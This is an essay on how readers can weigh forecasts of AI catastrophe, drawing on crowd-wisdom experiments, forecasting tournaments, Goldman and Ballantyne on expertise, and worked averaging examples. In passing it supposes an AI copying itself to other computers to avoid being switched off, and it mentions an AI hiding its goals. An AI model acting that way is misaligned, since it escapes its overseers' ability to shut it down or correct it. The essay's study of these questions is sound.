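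Answers within each group moved closer together, but different groups moved in different directions, so their errors could still partly cancel out. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, also beat the average of the whole auditorium's initial answers. A crowd can apparently benefit from both discussion and independence if people talk in small groups that don't hear one another.

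A group's accuracy also depends on how evenly influence is spread among its members. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people in different online networks estimate quantities such as calories. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones, where a few people had much more influence than others. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence tended to help when a few initial guesses were extremely high, because it limited how far those guesses could shift the average.

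All these experiments used questions with definite answers, and most of the answers were already known. In a group of five, someone may remember a fact about Paris that helps the others. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI takeover, so discussion may help less.

The XPT gives some support to this doubt, since Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The format may have been part of the reason, but a better one probably wouldn't have produced agreement. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another had wanted to set up calls. But the sceptics and worried participants in FRI's 2023 project did talk in pairs on video, and they barely moved either.

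### Shared sources among the worried and the sceptical

On a forum about AI risk, a newcomer may find dozens of people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Many will have read the same few authors, such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, as well as one another's posts. This resembles a centralised network, in which the group is only about as reliable as its most influential members. If those authors reasoned well, the forum's average may be quite good, but the newcomer should judge it by their arguments rather than by how many readers agree.

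The XPT's specialists had a similar overlap, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. To see how much this could matter, suppose that everyone who had attended gave a probability above their own group's median. Then about 86% of the specialists who had never attended would be below the specialists' median, while only 55% of the superforecasters who had never attended would be below the superforecasters' median.

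This is an extreme case, and the real effect must be smaller, because people who go to meetups don't all hold the same views. Some may also have gone because they were already worried for good reasons. The attendance figures alone can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from shared sources.

The specialists don't seem to have simply repeated the movement's best-known numbers. A reader of the XPT announcement compared their forecasts with Ord's, which put existential risk over the next century at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. The specialists' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.55% and 3%, so they were more worried than Ord about nuclear war and less worried about AI. The definitions and periods differ slightly, and people can share arguments but reach different numbers, but copying would not easily explain these medians.

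Another reader observed that several of the most successful entrants in a forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. This might suggest that better forecasters are more worried, but the reader acknowledged that there were very few of these entrants and that their community ties could explain their agreement.

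Sceptics share sources too. Many superforecasters come from the same tournaments, where they learned to start from base rates and to expect slow change. These habits work well on most questions, but they may explain why the group underestimated AI progress. Outside the tournaments, ten colleagues who say that AI is a bubble may all have got the idea from the same article.

AI is becoming a shared source for forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult the same authoritative adviser. Two people who have never read each other's work could make the same mistake after asking the same chatbot. Kauk's results suggest that both would get an answer close to 10% if they asked about AI catastrophe.

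Agreement is more informative when it comes from people who distrust one another's sources. The sceptics and the worried group in FRI's 2023 project, for example, agreed that AI would very probably surpass people at most mental work this century. Their agreement is better evidence than the same forecast from twenty-two members of one forum, but both groups could still be wrong, since they follow much of the same news about AI.

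### Polls, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Polls, forecasting platforms and prediction markets can all turn many opinions into one number. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities and the site combines them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%.

| Method | Reward for accuracy | Who takes part | What participants can see |
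|---|---|---|---|
| Raw poll | Usually none | Invited people who agree to answer | No other answers, but much of the same news |
| Metaculus | Public scores and some prizes | Volunteers who choose their questions | The crowd's forecast, once the site reveals it |
| Prediction market | Profit | People willing to risk money | The current price |

Poll respondents answer separately, but they have little reason to research the question first. Metaculus users have more reason to, but they can also get a decent score by copying the crowd's forecast, which makes the crowd look larger without adding information. A trader who agrees with the market price can't expect to profit, so she has a reason to look for something that other traders have missed. But people who bet more have more influence on the price, and in a market with few traders, one rich and mistaken person can move it a long way.

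In the Good Judgment Project, a prediction market of volunteers was more accurate than a plain average of their forecasts but less accurate than the project's best formula for combining them. This suggests that how forecasts are combined matters at least as much as whether people trade.

More recently, no entry on ForecastBench reliably beat the crowd forecast shown with each question. Some of those crowd forecasts came from markets and others from forecasting platforms, so the result is a good sign for both but doesn't show which is better. A raw poll can also do fairly well, as the public's median forecast did on ForecastBench in 2024.

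All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few years. Nobody could collect profits or Metaculus points for correctly forecasting human extinction, so a Metaculus forecast of it is closer to a poll of people who enjoy forecasting. They have probably thought about the question longer than typical poll respondents have, and some have public track records, but they chose to take part and may have seen the crowd's forecast before giving their own.

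Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are more useful for earlier events, such as whether governments will sign an AI treaty by a given date, because forecasters can still gain or lose something when the question resolves. Even then, readers can't tell from the number of forecasters on a Metaculus question how many of them researched it before looking at the median.

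## How can a reader judge a forecaster who has no track record?

Most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe have never had a forecast scored, so a reader has to judge them in some other way. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), examined the general problem of how a listener who knows too little to settle a dispute between two apparent experts can decide which one to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence the listener might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

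He thinks past record may be the best of these. An ordinary person can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. People who are right repeatedly can therefore earn the trust of listeners who don't understand their methods. It is also reasonable to expect similar reliability from the students these experts train and the colleagues they recommend.

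Nobody can start such a chain for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction correctly. This also limits how much a reader can infer from credentials. The professors who award a doctorate in machine learning have built systems that work, so the degree is good evidence that its holder understands how such systems behave. It is much weaker evidence that the holder understands the parts of the question outside that field, such as how governments would respond. Track records on shorter-term questions about AI are still useful, but mainly for judging what someone says about the pace of progress.

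Agreement helps only if those who agree reached their views at least partly independently. So the evidence a reader can most often use is the forecaster's arguments and interests.

Goldman describes two ways to learn from a dispute between experts. A listener can check the premises and reasoning herself, which is difficult when they are technical, or she can watch how well each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. For example, many people object that we could switch a dangerous AI off. A worried forecaster who has thought about this should have a reply, perhaps that a capable system could first copy itself to other computers. An equally prepared sceptic should be able to explain why that would fail, or how people would find the copies.

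This method favours people who have debated the subject the longest. Some people have debated AI catastrophe for a decade, while many of the engineers and economists who doubt it work mainly on other things and have met the standard replies only once or twice. When an objection goes unanswered, the reader has reason to look for a better-prepared opponent before deciding that no answer exists.

### Experts outside their own field

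Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and found neither effect. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne calls this trespassing, which happens when an expert in one field passes judgement in another where they lack the evidence, the skills or both.

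Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing. Trespassers may believe that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. All three are common in arguments about AI. For example, an AI researcher may dismiss political science because a superintelligence would outwit any government, and a physicist may assume that being good at physics is enough preparation. Ballantyne accepts that such excuses are sometimes sound (nobody needs to study astrology before rejecting it), but he thinks trespassers rarely have good grounds for them.

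Research on learning supports his doubts about skills. In one Brazilian study, children who did arithmetic easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number, including one boy who had added the animals together.

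The results are more encouraging when the fields are close. Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but other historians did better than the students. By analogy, an economist's training in how technologies spread may help her predict how quickly companies will adopt AI, but it is less likely to help her judge whether an AI would hide its goals.

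One remedy is for experts to answer only the part of a question they know and state the rest as a condition. A biologist could estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill if someone released it, and let others judge whether an AI could make one. But someone has to combine these estimates into an overall probability, and that person will be an outsider to most of the fields involved. Ballantyne suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", and recommends doing so with colleagues from the other fields.

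Everyone who gives an overall probability of AI catastrophe is therefore trespassing in some field, including AI researchers and the people who tell them to stick to computers. A reader can't use the accusation to choose between two forecasters when it applies to both. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* adds that Ballantyne never properly explains who decides who is a trespasser, and that he overlooks the benefits outsiders can bring. The question of who decides is especially serious for AI, because if only people who build AI could judge its dangers, everyone judging them would have a career in the field.

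Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassing on another field is defensible more often than most philosophers think, but only if the outsider knows how and to whom to defer. By deferring they mean taking specialists' opinions and the state of the debate very seriously, which doesn't require agreement. So an outsider who describes the specialists' main positions in terms they would accept, and then explains where she disagrees, deserves more attention than one who seems not to know those positions.

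### Habits that go with accuracy

Forecasting tournaments let researchers find out what accurate forecasters have in common. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Participants first spent about two hours on psychological and political knowledge tests. The same people tended to do well throughout, so the researchers could look for the test results and working habits that went with accuracy.

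The best forecasters were better at spotting patterns and reasoning from examples, knew more about politics, and were more open-minded, meaning more willing to weigh evidence without favouring their existing opinions. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in a team were also linked to better accuracy, and probably helped cause it, because the organisers had assigned both at random.

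Both the size and the frequency of a forecaster's revisions matter. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large ones or to repeat their original number. The researchers also report in Scientific American that they gave about half of their subjects, chosen at random, an hour of training. The trained group made smaller, more frequent changes and was more accurate. This doesn't prove that the smaller changes caused the improvement, since such training also covers base rates and common errors of judgement, which could have helped on their own.

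A reader can check how a forecaster's dated estimates of AI risk have changed. Someone who went from 5% to 8% after a worrying experiment, then back to 7% after a safety technique worked, at least appears to be following the evidence. A jump from 1% to 50% in the week of Coxon's resignation was probably a reaction to the news, since Coxon's posts contained little that researchers hadn't said before. An estimate that has stayed at exactly 10% since 2022 also needs explaining, whether it comes from a researcher or a commentator. Small changes aren't always better, though, because a forecaster who sees a test result that really would triple the risk should triple her estimate.

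Most non-specialists never publish a series of estimates, but many explain their reasoning. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) uses software to compare the written explanations of better and worse forecasters in several tournaments. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, a comparison with past cases that gives the forecaster a base rate to start from.

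Top forecasters used such comparisons more often and wrote more about the past. They also scored higher on dialectical complexity, which means taking opposing views seriously and trying to reconcile them. Karvetski and colleagues distinguish this from giving more reasons for one side. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like those of top forecasters.

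These signs are also useful for judging essays about AI. A writer who predicts extinction but spends a page on why earlier fears about technology proved wrong is more promising than one who only adds more routes to disaster. So is a writer who is reassuring about AI but admits that it has repeatedly surpassed experts' expectations. But the signs are easy to fake. The software identified comparisons with past cases largely by words such as "year", "average" and "last", and anyone can add a few of those, along with a "however", to a conclusion they had already reached. A human reader can check whether the opposing point changed the forecast.

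You can't learn much about a forecaster's accuracy from any single habit. Suppose you choose the more open-minded of two forecasters. If the correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy were 0.2, you would pick the more accurate person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin, assuming that both qualities follow a bell curve. Even a correlation of 0.5, which is high for a psychological trait, would raise that to only 67%. Several good signs together are stronger evidence, although they overlap, since open-minded people are probably also the ones who write about opposing views.

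The tournament participants were also unusually well educated. In the study by Mellers and colleagues, all had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. A habit that distinguishes good forecasters from average ones in that group may work differently among streamers or poll respondents.

More importantly, the questions in these tournaments typically ran for a few weeks to a little over a year. In the 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues describe, 279 of the 399 questions were about politics and international relations, and only 15 were about technology. Frequent updating helps on such questions partly because news keeps arriving until the deadline. Someone forecasting extinction by 2100 gets much less relevant news, and may spend decades making small, careful changes to an initial estimate that was badly wrong.

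*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts over decades on some subjects, but it is hard to say in advance which ones. Unlike AI, these subjects also move slowly, and they were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance.

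### Confidence

Goldman says that quick, smooth answers to hard questions can be a sign of knowledge, because someone who has already considered an objection will answer it faster. But he calls the sign problematic, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as fluent. People who earn a living from talks or videos also get a lot of practice at sounding sure.

Confidence can also come from ignorance. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know, because recognising a good answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. A group can also become more confident without becoming significantly more accurate, as happened with the Zurich students who saw one another's estimates.

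Hesitant wording is, if anything, a slightly good sign. According to Karvetski and colleagues, an earlier study of a public forecasting site found that better forecasters used more words like "maybe" and "perhaps". Such words don't necessarily make a forecast vague. "Perhaps 3% by 2050" can still be scored because it gives a probability and a date.

A confident speaker who turns out to be wrong should lose a lot of trust. Suppose that some people who say "95%" are right 95% of the time and others only 60%, and that a stranger who says "95%" is equally likely to be either kind. If her prediction fails, you should be 89% sure that she is the overconfident kind, because such people are wrong eight times as often (40% of the time rather than 5%). If it succeeds, you should be only 61% sure that she is well calibrated, so it would take five successes to make up for one failure.

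You learn more from a failed prediction when the forecaster was confident in it. You learn very little when a prediction made at 60% fails, since a well-calibrated person misses 40% of those. The quickest way to check an unfamiliar commentator is therefore to find their most confident claims about AI, such as that a certain job would vanish by 2025 or that language models would never manage serious mathematics, and see what happened. One failure doesn't make the person's next claim false, but it is a reason to read their "certainly" as something closer to "probably".

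A commentator's response to her own mistakes is also evidence of her reliability. If she points out an error and changes her later forecasts, she has at least one of the habits associated with accuracy.

### Money, attention and politics

People often dismiss a forecast because of who pays the forecaster. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from bias, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader who knew only who funded each report would still be right to treat the two groups differently.

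Testimony has weight only if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. If an independent reviewer praises 90% of good drugs and 20% of bad ones, her praise multiplies the odds that a drug is good by 4.5. If a company's reviewer praises 98% of good drugs and 80% of bad ones, his praise multiplies those odds by only about 1.2. His criticism, however, multiplies the odds that a drug is bad by ten, slightly more than hers would, so people who speak against their own interests deserve particular attention.

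Many people who speak about AI have reasons both to alarm others and to reassure them, so it can be hard to tell what their interests are.

| Speaker | Possible reasons to alarm | Possible reasons to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Video maker | Frightening titles attract views | Some audiences want to hear that the fear is hype |
| Safety nonprofit | Donors give more when a danger seems urgent | Staff may want to stay on good terms with AI companies |
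| AI company | A product that sounds powerful may raise the company's value, and new rules may hurt rivals more | Frightened voters may demand strict regulation |
| Politician | Voters reward someone who promises protection | Industry groups spend heavily on elections |

ControlAI's paid videos include one called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". But an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, on the risk that people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Some of the movement's most influential donors were in fact early investors in Anthropic. On the other side, the industry-backed campaign groups that attack "doomers" want few restrictions on AI, whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%.

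A forecaster's motive is a reason to give the forecast less weight, which leaves you closer to what you thought before. It doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, or in which direction, so it isn't a reason to believe the opposite. If a charity is said to exaggerate the danger of AI to raise money, for example, it doesn't follow that there is no danger.

A forecaster's motives matter much less for judging their arguments than for judging their testimony. Suppose a lobbyist for an AI company points out that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories. Her salary is a good reason not to take her word for how serious this obstacle is, but an engineer could assess it without knowing who raised it. A paid speaker is more likely to leave out inconvenient facts, though, so it makes sense to look for the strongest counterargument before accepting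 the argument.

### Three claims

These methods can be tried on three claims of the kind that non-specialists often meet. To decide how far to move, a reader can take a weighted average of her own probability and the speaker's:

new estimate = (1 − w) × her estimate + w × the speaker's estimate

Here w is the share of the decision the reader is willing to leave to the speaker. She has to use her judgement to choose it, but writing it down makes it harder to accept uncritically a claim from someone she would never have consulted. Both estimates must be for the same event and date.

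The *Memes > Doom* collection includes a YouTube video whose title contains "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" and credits it to "Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton. Journalists use that nickname for other researchers too, so a viewer can first check who is speaking. The viewer can then check when the interview took place, since channels often reuse old clips, and whether the speaker says the words in the title or the channel made them up. Drew Spartz's "murder" video is a reminder that the person who picks a title may be trying to attract viewers.

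The viewer would then have to ask what "everything" means. It could mean jobs, warfare, scientific research or human survival, and an enthusiast who expects AI to cure most diseases could use the same title. The viewer would also need a probability and a description of what the world would look like at the deadline if the forecast were wrong.

The title alone shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because it doesn't give one. If the speaker in the video predicts something definite, such as AI doing most office work by 2028, the reader might reasonably expect faster progress than before. That would affect her estimate only as far as it depends on the speed of progress. If the speaker only repeats a number she already knew he believed, she has no new evidence to consider.

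A reader sees that a friend has reposted "10% within a decade" without explanation. She can trace the figure to its origin, and may find that it comes from Evan Hubinger, who said "over 10%" and was talking about human extinction. She can look up his job, his employer and his past statements. She would have to ask him how he arrived at the number, whether it assumes that governments do nothing, and what evidence would make him lower it to 5%.

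The repost is evidence for the figure only if the friend would have been less likely to share it if it were wrong. Goldman shows that this holds even for a follower who doesn't always agree with his leader. If the friend passes on 80% of what Hubinger says, regardless of whether it is right, his agreement adds no evidence.

Hubinger's own view deserves some weight. He works on alignment and knows systems that the public hasn't seen, but much of the question lies outside his field, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs like his. If a reader gives his view a weight of one fifth, treats his figure as 10%, and had put the risk over the same decade at 2%, her estimate should rise to 3.6%. If she had started at 30%, it should fall to 26%.

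The claim **"AI can never be dangerous"** is already false if taken literally, because AI agents broke into real companies' computer systems in 2026. The speaker probably means that AI can never cause a catastrophe. A reader can check now whether the speaker gives a reason, and whether it covers all future systems or only today's chatbots. For example, a speaker might say that AI "only predicts the next word". That describes how a language model produces text, but people can connect the model to tools that send emails, write programs and spend money.

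If a forecaster says AI will never cause a catastrophe, a reader would have to ask which step towards catastrophe is impossible, and why it will stay impossible. The reader could also ask for the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 and what would change the forecaster's mind. Many people who say "never" will settle for "very unlikely" when asked for a number, which is much easier to defend. Someone who insists on 0% is claiming to know what no future machine will be able to do, and confident sceptics have been wrong about that before, including about chess.

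If a forecaster gives no reasons, the reader has little cause to change her own estimate. Suppose instead that he is a thoughtful engineer who first says "never" but, when pressed, says 0.5% by 2100. She might give his estimate a weight of one tenth, which would lower hers from 5% to about 4.6%. If she had taken his "never" as a sincere 0%, hers would have fallen to 4.5%, so his exaggeration would have made almost no difference.

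An extremely high forecast can change a reader's estimate a great deal. If her own estimate is 5% and she gives a speaker a weight of one tenth, a forecast of 10% moves her to 5.5%, but a forecast of 99% moves her to 14.4%. Switching to a geometric mean doesn't solve the problem, because a single forecast of 0% would then reduce the whole estimate to zero. She has to adjust the weight instead, and should give less of it to a speaker who forecasts 99% or 0% without very strong evidence.
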